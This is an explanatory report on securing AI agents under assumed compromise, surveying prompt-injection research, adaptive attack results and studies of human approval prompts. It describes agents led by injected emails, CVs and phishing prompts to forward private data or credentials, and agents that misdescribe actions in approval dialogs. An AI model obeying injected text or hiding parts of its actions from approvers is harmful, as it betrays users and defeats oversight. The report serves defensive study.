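# Designing AI agent security on the assumption that content, models, dependencies, credentials and providers can fail

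## What an agent is and what it means to assume compromise

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. If an agent has access to a mailbox or a payment system, an error that would give a chatbot's reader a wrong answer may lead the agent to send a message or spend money. Agents are also harder to predict than ordinary business software, because their next action depends on text they have just read, and strangers can write some of that text.

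Assuming compromise means designing such a system as if one of its parts had already failed or come under an attacker's control, and asking what harm could still follow. Several of the main concepts come from work on shared military and commercial computers in the 1970s. They apply fairly well to agents, except for the language model itself.

### One request, from instruction to effect

Suppose an office worker asks a mail agent to go through the morning's messages and draft replies. A program called the harness, which supplies the model with instructions and context and carries out its tool calls, first combines the request with other material into one long piece of text. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) lists the usual parts of this text: the developer's standing instructions about the agent's purpose and limits, the user's query, and material from the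 agent's memory or from outside sources. The model's context is all the text and other input it receives at this point.

The model replies with more text, which may include a tool call (a structured request such as "list unread messages"). The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so the harness reads the request, contacts the mail service using access the worker has granted, and adds the result to the context. The model produces its next output from that longer context, and the cycle repeats until an output contains no tool call.

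Now suppose that one message comes from a stranger and carries hidden instructions to collect sensitive mail and forward it to the stranger's address. (The example is from *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a briefing by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.) The harness adds this message to the context. If the model then outputs a search for mail about salaries, followed by a call to send the results to the stranger, the harness carries out both. At every step the credentials are valid and the tools work as intended. The attack consists of text and of reads that the worker is entitled to make until the harness sends the mail, an effect that nobody can reliably undo.

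This is prompt injection, an attack in which text given to a model makes it depart from the task its user or operator authorised. It is indirect when the text arrives in retrieved content, as it does here. The attacker then needs only a way to place text where the agent will read it, not an account on the system. Díaz and colleagues point out that each round of planning in the agent's loop gives hostile data another chance to redirect the work. An injected instruction can also outlast the task if the agent stores it in memory as a "fact" from some document.

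### Why a prompt has no enforced boundary

Programmers faced a similar problem with databases in the 1990s. A website that looks up customers might build its query by pasting the visitor's input into a line of SQL, the language of database commands. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then change the command. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer gives the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for the gap. The database always treats that text as a value, so it can never become part of the command.

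A model's context does not separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database engine executes instructions and handles data separately, whereas a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. In his example, recruitment software asks a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model receives that line in the same stream as the recruiter's criteria.

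Developers can label the parts of a context, for example by wrapping retrieved text in tags, and they can train a model to rank the developer's instructions above anything in a document. This helps, but the tags are only more tokens. Their effect depends on training, and nothing enforces them. David C thinks there is a good chance that no complete fix, of the kind databases have, will ever exist, though this forecast could be wrong. Díaz and colleagues, who write for a company that builds such models, concede the narrower point that current architectures do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt. Only measurement can show how often a given model follows hostile text.

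### Older ideas that carry over

David C proposes that designers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of thinking of prompt injection as code injection. The phrase goes back to Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

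Hardy traced the fault to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's rights. It could not specify which to use for a given write. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone induces it to use legitimate authority that they themselves lack. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would then write debugging output only with authority the user had given it.

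The mail agent fits the pattern because it reads and sends with the worker's authority on behalf of a stranger who has none. The same problem can arise without hidden text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in guidance written jointly with American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies, describes a hypothetical employee outside the privileged IT group who asks a patching agent to update every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has the file permissions. Tymshare could repair its compiler, but on David C's account a language model stays confusable, so the designer can only reduce how often it is confused and how much harm that can do.

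The harm from a compromise depends on what the agent is able to do, which the principle of least privilege limits. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wanted primarily to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the rule applies as much to an agent that makes mistakes as to one that has been hijacked. An agent that only drafts replies needs no permission to send them. The principle is harder to apply to general-purpose agents, because each request calls for different permissions. Díaz and colleagues therefore want an agent's permissions to change with the current task, rather than stay at a fixed minimum as in older practice.

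*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a way to enforce limits on programs, called the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user behind it may do. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

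A language model told to refuse dangerous requests meets none of those conditions. Text in the context can alter its behaviour, it may not check whether a request is dangerous, and nobody can test it exhaustively. So the check has to sit outside the model. Google's version, which Díaz and colleagues call a policy engine, intercepts a proposed action before it is executed. In their example, the engine blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500, regardless of the model's own assessment.

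Zero trust applies the same suspicion to networks. Both OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) and the agencies' guidance cite *Zero Trust Architecture*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as the reference for zero trust. Under this approach, the system checks identity and authority before granting access to each resource, and a request gets no extra trust for coming from inside the company's perimeter. Older network defences treated everything inside the perimeter as safe. Anderson had noticed the underlying weakness in 1972. Networked computers accepted each other's communications as valid on the questionable assumption that the other machine was secure, so an intruder who controlled one could compromise the rest. An agent can be inside the perimeter with a valid login and still read mail from outside, so its location is little evidence that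 its requests are safe.

### Six working assumptions

None of these ideas tells a designer which parts of an agent to distrust. Six assumptions cover the parts that most agents depend on.

- Retrieved content may be hostile. That includes web pages, mail and documents, and also whatever text the agent's tools return.
- The model may err with no attacker present. Díaz and colleagues give the case of a user who asks an agent to email Mike about a project, and the agent picks the wrong Mike. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it, which would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked for.
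- The user may miss danger. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click passively through requests for confirmation, so that the procedure yields only an illusion of oversight. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person is asked to approve more actions, is one reason to expect this.
- A dependency may be compromised. Because tools return content straight into the context, the Frontier Model Forum notes, a compromised tool can run hostile code and inject hostile instructions at the same time.
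- A credential may be stolen. Agents prove who they are with secret keys or tokens. A thief who holds one can act as the agent, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the resulting audit logs can look legitimate.
- A provider may fail. A provider is a company that runs the model, the agent platform or an intermediary through which their traffic passes, and a breach or an outage there may reach many customers at once.

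To assume a failure is to plan for what would happen if it occurred, without predicting that it will. A designer who assumes that a key has leaked works out what its holder could do, and for how long. This is useful whether the chance of a leak is one in ten a year or one in ten thousand. Anderson likewise wrote of a "presumed malicious" user without suggesting that Air Force staff were mostly spies. He presumed malice because nobody could vouch for every user once people without the highest clearance shared a machine with secret files. Earlier designers had presumed a benign environment, and their controls were there to contain accidents.

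Likelihood still matters when the designer decides how much to spend. Giving a credential a short expiry date usually costs little and is worth doing even if theft is rare. Keeping a second model provider ready in case the first one fails costs much more, and a small firm whose agent drafts newsletters may reasonably accept the risk of having no backup. But a designer who assumes compromise can't skip considering a failure just because it seems improbable.

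### What still has to be trusted

A designer cannot assume that every component is compromised at once. Suppose the designer of the mail agent wants to guarantee that no message leaves for an unapproved address, even if the model follows a stranger's instructions. A gateway in front of the mail service can check each recipient against a list of approved addresses. The guarantee then depends on the gateway's code, the list and whoever can edit it, the service that identifies the agent, and the underlying operating system and hardware. If an attacker controls all of those too, there is no guarantee left, and adding another checker would only make the guarantee depend on that checker. The components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold are called its trusted computing base. "Trusted" here means depended upon, so a trusted component may still be untrustworthy.

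The trusted computing base varies with the guarantee. For the rule about recipients, the model is outside it, but the worker's attention is inside it if the worker can override the gateway with a click. For a guarantee that nobody outside the company can read the mail, a remote model provider is inside it, because the mail is sent to the provider as part of the context. It is easy to misjudge whether the harness belongs in the trusted computing base. OpenAI cautions that a harness does not inherently provide isolation, which depends on the environment and controls around it. If a harness checks commands but runs under the same account as the commands it permits, one of those commands may be able to rewrite the checks, in which case the harness fails the tamper-proof condition.

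Anderson's case for keeping the trusted part small was based on real systems. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, suspended its memory checks during most of its own work for user programs, so the operating system had to count as part of the security mechanism. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to examine in full. Current operating systems are far larger, so an agent's trusted computing base is unlikely to be small by Anderson's standard. The realistic aim is to keep the agent-specific part small and to know what the rest consists of. Anderson's reference monitor also presupposed reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and properly working hardware.

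### How vendors and governments frame the problem

OpenAI, Google and the government agencies agree on most of this but differ on what it permits. OpenAI treats the agent as a new kind of actor inside a company, and its central point is that a valid credential does not establish which actions anyone has authorised. In the subscription renewal example, the vendor and the amount could both be within the rules while the contract is outside the task. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to the task and adding an independent boundary, which is a control outside the model that limits an action whatever the model outputs. It also asks companies to judge each deployment by the harm still possible with the controls in place.

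Díaz and colleagues put more weight on combining fixed rules with models that assess context. It is hard to write a fixed rule that distinguishes a legitimate request to "summarise this and send it" from theft of the same document, and attackers can fool a model, so Google uses both.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether another solution, or dropping a low-value process, would carry less risk. But the same guidance recommends human approval before an agent takes high-impact actions, which makes most sense if some organisations will go beyond low-risk work anyway. OpenAI, which sells agents, is less strict. It expects companies to widen an agent's capabilities as they gather evidence that its limits work, and gives the example of an agent that processes routine invoices. David C writes that if a system cannot tolerate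 the risk that remains after the safeguards, it may be a poor use for a language model.

Sources also disagree somewhat about how new the problem is. The Frontier Model Forum says existing cybersecurity frameworks were not designed for the challenges agents pose, whereas the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want agent security handled within those frameworks. Their practical advice differs little, since the Forum still recommends restricted permissions and isolated execution.

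The provider gets the least scrutiny as something that might be compromised. OpenAI's table of eight attack and failure classes to test includes prompt injection and supply-chain compromise, but not a compromised model provider. OpenAI divides responsibilities between customer and provider, and advises customers to learn what evidence a provider can supply about the controls it operates. This guidance establishes who should act when a provider fails, but it does not limit the damage.

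## How well models recognise hostile content

By late 2026, the most robust models ignore nearly every hostile instruction written in advance. Attackers that can revise their instructions after a failed attempt still succeed. In one recent test, they did so in a third of the scenarios against the strongest model tested. A mail agent may meet either kind of attack, so a designer needs to know which kind each result measures.

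### How the defences work

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes the instruction hierarchy, OpenAI's scheme for training a model to rank instructions. Every input carries a label for its privilege level (system, developer, user or tool response), and the model learns to follow the higher level when two instructions conflict. The stranger's email in the earlier example would arrive in a tool response, which has the lowest privilege level. But only the model applies this ranking, and it can misjudge where text came from. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites research on models' internal workings which found that injected text in the user's style registers as user text even inside tags that mark it as tool output.

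Ranking also does little when the hostile instruction arrives through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

Microsoft uses spotlighting to mark untrusted text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Like other tags in a context, the marks can't stop a model from following instructions in the text, and the measured benefit can be small. Damianakis and Psounis report that spotlighting removed only 7.3% of the distinct vulnerabilities in ASPIRE, a separate red-teaming project (one that attacks a system to test it).

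A classifier is a separate model that reads incoming text and flags what looks like an injection. The harness can then drop the flagged text before it enters the context. But the classifier can be wrong, and an attacker can try to disguise an instruction so that the classifier does not flag it but the agent's model can still interpret it. ASPIRE also tested a classifier called PI-Guard, which lowered the attack success rate more than spotlighting did but did not reduce the number of attack methods that worked at least once.

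Safeguards around a model can still make a large difference. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the test report its developer published with the model. Attacks on the model as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards and in 0.5% with them. These figures measure the safeguards together, so they don't show how much a classifier contributes by itself.

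Adversarial training puts attacks into the model's training and rewards the model for ignoring them and finishing the user's task. This needs a large and varied supply of attacks, which OpenAI now generates with an attacking model called GPT-Red. OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models at the same time. In each round, GPT-Red could edit one tool response or a few unprivileged files, test versions of its attack on a defender, and submit a final one. It earned a reward if the attack worked, and the defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing its task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

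Adversarial training can leave a model vulnerable to kinds of attack that the training did not cover. In early trials with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of strategies, so OpenAI added more defenders. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which researchers trained a model on extra attacks that clustered around two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. When Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted.

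### Why fixed tests misled

Early benchmarks tested models against fixed lists of attacks. Their results are a poor guide to how a model handles adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence and changes approach.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, describes attacks on twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's own safety rules). Attack success rates against most of these defences had originally been reported as near zero. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), Nasr's group used a language model to generate variations on each attack. Damianakis and Psounis report that the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

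That result is out of date because it concerned the defences and models of 2025, and developers have since trained models against much stronger attackers. But it changed how people test. A low attack success rate is now considered weak evidence unless researchers also report whether the attacker could adapt and how many times it tried.

"Attack success rate" can also mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt does. More attempts at each scenario can lower the first figure but not the second.

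### Replayed attacks

Much of the evidence about human attackers comes from a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including co-authors from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government AI institutes, describe it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Contestants attacked models interactively and, according to Kurakin and colleagues, consistently found ways past frontier models' defences. Developers now replay attacks from the competition against newer models.

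Anthropic reports one such test in the system card for Claude Opus 5. The Japanese site TechFeed gives its size as 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. It replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models had almost stopped failing. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 variant. (One scenario out of 28 would be 3.6%, so the 2.0% is presumably an average over many draws from the pool of attacks.)

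Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI reran human attacks from the 2025 competition on GPT-5.6 and found that none worked, after a manual check showed that the only recorded success had been misgraded. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure of 20.0%. Differences between the attack sets may explain part of the gap. OpenAI's set contains only attacks on function calling, whereas Anthropic's also includes attacks on coding and graphical interfaces and favours attacks that work widely. Each company's figure also favours its own model.

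Still, replayed attacks succeed much less often than they did. Kurakin and colleagues report success rates below 1% for attacks transferred from the competition to recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios for Opus 5 as a browser agent.

### Attackers that learn

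Wallace and colleagues also had GPT-Red write new attacks for the competition's scenarios, letting it query the target model and see the responses. On average, fewer than 4% of its attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded, with no safeguards around the model. But GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In tests on material kept out of training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks and all agentic coding, between 11% and just under 50% of attacks succeeded, though some of those successes may be grading errors.

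Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reported a stronger attack in November 2026. They set sixteen agents to work on each scenario, in eight teams that shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Each agent could query the target 20 times, for a total of 320 queries. The agents saw a score and what the target did, but not its hidden reasoning. Google turned off the defences that normally surround its models. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new frontier model, was both the strongest attacker and the most robust target.

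The strength of the attacking model made a large difference. In the main comparison, three weaker Gemini models attacking Argon had broken none of the 100 scenarios after 150 queries. Argon attacking itself had broken 13 by that point and 34 by the end. Tests with only the weaker attackers would have made Argon look immune.

The swarm's goals were mostly harmless, so the 34% success rate does not measure how often an attacker could steal data. An attack counted as a success if the target made a particular tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure after booking a tutoring session. A model might do that and still refuse to forward salary records. Kurakin and colleagues reply, reasonably, that harmless goals isolate whether a model follows the ranking of instructions, and that an attacker can chain innocent steps into a harmful action. They also ran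 a smaller comparison on an established benchmark with openly malicious goals, a weaker attacker and Google's outer defences on. That attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries.

Attackers don't need a frontier model. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model of about four billion parameters, rewarding it for each successful attack. The model learned nothing when trained directly against GPT-5.6-Terra, because every attack failed and earned no reward. So they started with an easier target and moved to harder ones in stages. The trained attacker also succeeded against six models it had never trained against, including GPT-6-Luna, on which the benchmark's fixed attack and the untrained attacker had both scored 0%.

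*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in agents that operate a computer through its screen. A fixed attack succeeded in 4% of 50 cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and in none against Gemini 3.5 Flash. An attacker that analysed its own failures succeeded far more often against both. *SIR* counted an attack as successful only if the agent also finished the user's task, which leaves the user less reason to suspect anything.

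The table gives attack success in each test. Where it shows two rates, they follow the order of the attempt counts.

| Test | What the attacker could do | Attempts | Counted over | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark (Schneier, TechFeed) | Replay human attacks | 1; 15 | 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | Opus 5: 0.2%; 2.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.1%; 20.0% |
| GPT-Red (Wallace and colleagues) | Query the target and revise | No count given with the result | Attempts on the competition's scenarios | GPT-5.6: below 4% |
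| Agent swarm (Kurakin and colleagues) | Query the target, see a score, share notes | 150; 320 | 100 scenarios | Gemini 4 Argon: 13%; 34%. Gemini 3.8 Flash: 66%; 90%. Kimi K3: 95%; 99%. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: 99%; 99% |
| Trained attacker (Yin and colleagues) | Train on the target by querying it | 1; 10 | 560 test cases | GPT-5.6-Terra: 18.3%; 45.0% |
| Same attacker, new targets (Yin and colleagues) | Write new attacks with no training on the target | 1; 10 | 560 test cases | GPT-6-Luna: 21.4%; 47.3%. Gemini-3.6-flash: 6.6%; 21.8% |
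| Computer use (Xiong and colleagues) | See the agent's actions and revise | Up to 10 | 50 cases | Opus 4.8: 24%. Gemini 3.5 Flash: 28% |

### Do the results conflict?

Boris Cherny of Anthropic calls Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). None of these adaptive studies tested that model. Kurakin and Yin tested no Claude models, Xiong's group tested none later than Opus 4.8, and Damianakis and Psounis attacked only the smaller Haiku 5.5. Opus 5 may resist attacks better than the models that failed, but Argon also had a perfect score until a stronger attacker tried.

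Another objection is that the adaptive tests give attackers unrealistic advantages. Attackers see the user's task, learn whether each attempt worked, and can fail repeatedly without being banned. Damianakis and Psounis accept this about their own test. They write that someone attacking a real deployment rarely knows its details and risks getting caught with every failed attempt. On this view, a replay is closer to what most agents will face, since copying an old attack takes little effort.

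An attacker can practise on a simulation or another model, so hundreds of failed attempts may never show up in the victim's logs. OpenAI let GPT-Red refine its attacks on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then aimed it at the real machine. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: cutting an item's price to 50 cents, ordering expensive stock and offering it at that price, and cancelling another customer's order. Yin's attacker succeeded against GPT-6-Luna without having trained on it. In Xiong's study, lessons from attacking Opus 4.6 helped in attacks on Opus 4.8 and a Gemini model.

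Both sets of results can be right, because replays measure protection against attacks already in circulation, while adaptive tests measure what happens when an attacker works to get past the defence. Schneier similarly regards prevention as impossible in the general case but credits developers with getting much better at blocking specific cases.

### From one attempt to many

If a model obeys 0.1% of the hostile messages it reads, 10,000 such messages will lead to 10 successful attacks on average. The average is the same if the messages resemble one another, but the actual number is less predictable. Ten thousand unrelated attacks would probably produce about ten successes, whereas one message sent to 10,000 customers who all use the same agent might produce none or thousands.

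A different question is how likely one persistent attacker is to succeed at least once. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the probability after 100 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5%.

Anthropic reports a lower figure on the older Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Rounding alone could explain why the second figure is lower than 100 independent attempts at 0.1% would give, since a true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% and give about 5.4%.

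Rounding can't explain the gap between other published figures and the rates that independent attempts would produce. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates on that model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

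The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. An average of 0.1% can arise in several ways:

- Every scenario has a 0.1% chance per attempt. After 100 attempts, 9.5% have fallen.
- One scenario in a thousand always falls and the rest never do. After 100 attempts the rate is still 0.1%.
- In 8% of scenarios each attempt has a 1.25% chance, and the others are immune. After 100 attempts, about 5.7% have fallen.

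All three would produce the same single-attempt rate. If each scenario *i* has a fixed chance *pᵢ* of being broken on any attempt, and attempts are independent, the share broken after *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*. This can't exceed the result of using the average chance in the formula, because the curve flattens as *p* rises, so variation between scenarios lowers the repeated rate.

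An attacker who learns from earlier attempts may have a higher chance of success on the hundredth attempt than on the first. The swarm results are weak evidence of this. Attacks had succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios after 150 queries. If the chance per query had stayed constant, they would have succeeded in about 26 by the 320th query, and variation between scenarios should have lowered that number, but they succeeded in 34. Luck could explain some of the excess in a sample this small.

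The success rate for a single attempt therefore does not determine the rate over repeated attempts, which can exceed the independence formula's prediction when the attacker learns. Rates also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment produced no successes. In a graphical interface, attacks on the same model succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the latter rate to 57.1%.

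### When recognition alone is enough

The tolerable failure rate depends on how many hostile messages will arrive and how much harm one success would do. If a company expects its payment agent to receive 10,000 hostile messages a year and will accept a 1% chance of any fraudulent payment in that time, it needs a failure rate of about one in a million per message. The roughly 0.1% that Anthropic reports for Opus 4.7 is a thousand times too high. A test of 129 scenarios without a failure includes far too few attacks to establish a rate of one in a million.

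No attack success rate published so far justifies relying on recognition alone for payments, deletions, changes to permissions or sending private data outside the company, so these actions also need an independent boundary. Even a measured rate of one in a million would not be enough, because it would describe only the attackers in the test, and Argon's results show how much a rate can change when a better attacker comes along. Willison reaches much the same conclusion from a public challenge that drew 6,000 failed attempts. He grants that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against production systems in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

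Recognition can be enough where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. An agent that sorts mail into folders, or drafts replies it cannot send, might reasonably be used if each hostile message has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. Ten bad results in 10,000 hostile messages would be a nuisance, and even a 1% rate might be tolerable for sorting mail. This assumes that the agent has no other way to send data out and that nobody acts on its output without checking it. A summary written by a hijacked agent can mislead a reader into making a payment.

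## How well users catch dangerous actions

The usual second safeguard against a model obeying a hostile message is to ask a person for approval before the agent acts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found such approval prompts in 15 of the 21 production agent systems it examined. But in two controlled studies, participants approved between about a quarter and two-thirds of the requests they should have refused, depending on the permission system and what it showed them.

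### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, concludes from this that human approval has become "a formality". That may be true, but the approval rate can't establish it, because it doesn't separate harmless requests from harmful ones.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%. A reviewer who approves 93% has refused 70 requests, which could include all 10 dangerous ones or none of them. Counting the wrong approvals requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

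Anthropic says that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. According to Resilient Cyber's account of Anthropic's data, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in. This is reasonable for code they can restore from a backup, but interrupting the agent doesn't undo an email it has already sent.

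### Four ways an approval goes wrong

Users sometimes approve actions they should reject because they are tired of approval prompts, and the remedy is to show them fewer. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. Anthropic cut the number of prompts by 84% by running Claude Code in a sandbox, where most actions need no permission.

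Showing fewer prompts doesn't help users who can't understand the ones that remain. Anthropic gives the example of `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in .tmp in a folder and its subfolders. Most developers can work that out, but Anthropic doesn't expect it of the office workers who use Cowork, its agent for general work, so it gives Cowork fixed boundaries.

Even an attentive expert can approve a dangerous action if its description is misleading. In many systems the agent writes the text that the user reads before approving, and the security firm Checkmarx has shown that an attacker can forge the contents of these dialogs. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, blind-copies the attacker and describes everything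 about the email except the blind copy, so the description gives the user no reason to refuse.

The user may also have supplied the hostile instruction. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, an employee ran a prompt that a researcher had emailed them. Claude sent out cloud keys in 24 of 25 runs, but that number measures how reliably the model followed one prompt, not what share of employees would fall for the email.

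An approval screen might not have stopped the theft, because the employee already thought the steps were routine work. Seeing the outside address might still have given them a second chance to notice the theft. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have stopped it.

### What controlled studies found

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 actions that an agent proposed. Half of the actions broke a restriction that the agent's user had set. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an external auditor "summary totals only". An injected instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks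 ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it is forbidden.

Four groups of 20 people saw different screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
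| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have reduced harmful approvals further. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more, and the analysis was exploratory. Even with the best screen, people approved almost one in four harmful requests.

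In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. No attacker was involved. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 96 of 238 requests for actions that overreached (40.3%). Approval varied widely by action. Thirty let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, they approved 32% of the requests.

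Yan's results also complicate the fatigue explanation, because people who saw fewer prompts did not make more careful decisions. In a second group, a model approved some actions automatically, so people saw 10 prompts instead of 18. They approved 46.1% of the overreach. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts each, yet approved 66.8% of the overreach that reached them. However, a session of about 11 minutes is too short to reproduce weeks of repetition. People in the third group also saw no prompts for any kind of action they had already banned, so the 66.8% leaves out some of their more cautious decisions.

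Noticing that an agent has been hijacked seems to be harder still. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing between job candidates, with agents the researchers had compromised, then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people shown only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 25% of those who saw an alert that interrupted their work. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so this comparison needs caution. Only 2.7% correctly described the attack. The study measured awareness after the event, and some participants might still have refused a clear request to send data away.

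Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the visible checks. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. A user's confidence is therefore an unreliable sign that they have checked the code properly.

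These two studies appear to disagree about expertise. In Dissanayake's, advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the faults and beginners 16.7%, though the groups had only seven and six people. In Li's, domain professionals noticed slightly less than general users (6.8% against 9.6% with the disclaimer), a gap that could be chance. Both results make sense if expertise helps people judge the work but not the process that produced it. For example, knowing Python helps someone find a bug but doesn't help them notice that hidden text in a CV has changed the ranking of candidates.

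Real users will probably do worse than these participants, because dangerous requests are rarer outside the laboratory. Half of the proposals in Hossain's study were harmful, as were seven of the 18 in Yan's if overreach counts as harm. Dissanayake and colleagues found limited evidence that vigilance fades quickly. People caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between.

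### An approval that carries information

A prompt that says "Allow send_email?" leaves the user to guess at everything that matters. For the auditor's file, a better screen would show:

- the effect: an email with one attachment, report.csv
- every recipient, including blind copies: the external auditor only
- the data: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and the user's instruction was "summary totals only"
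- whether it can be undone: nobody can reliably recall the message once it has gone

Hossain and colleagues tested most of these elements together. They did not test reversibility separately, but knowing whether an action can be undone helps the user judge how much care the decision deserves.

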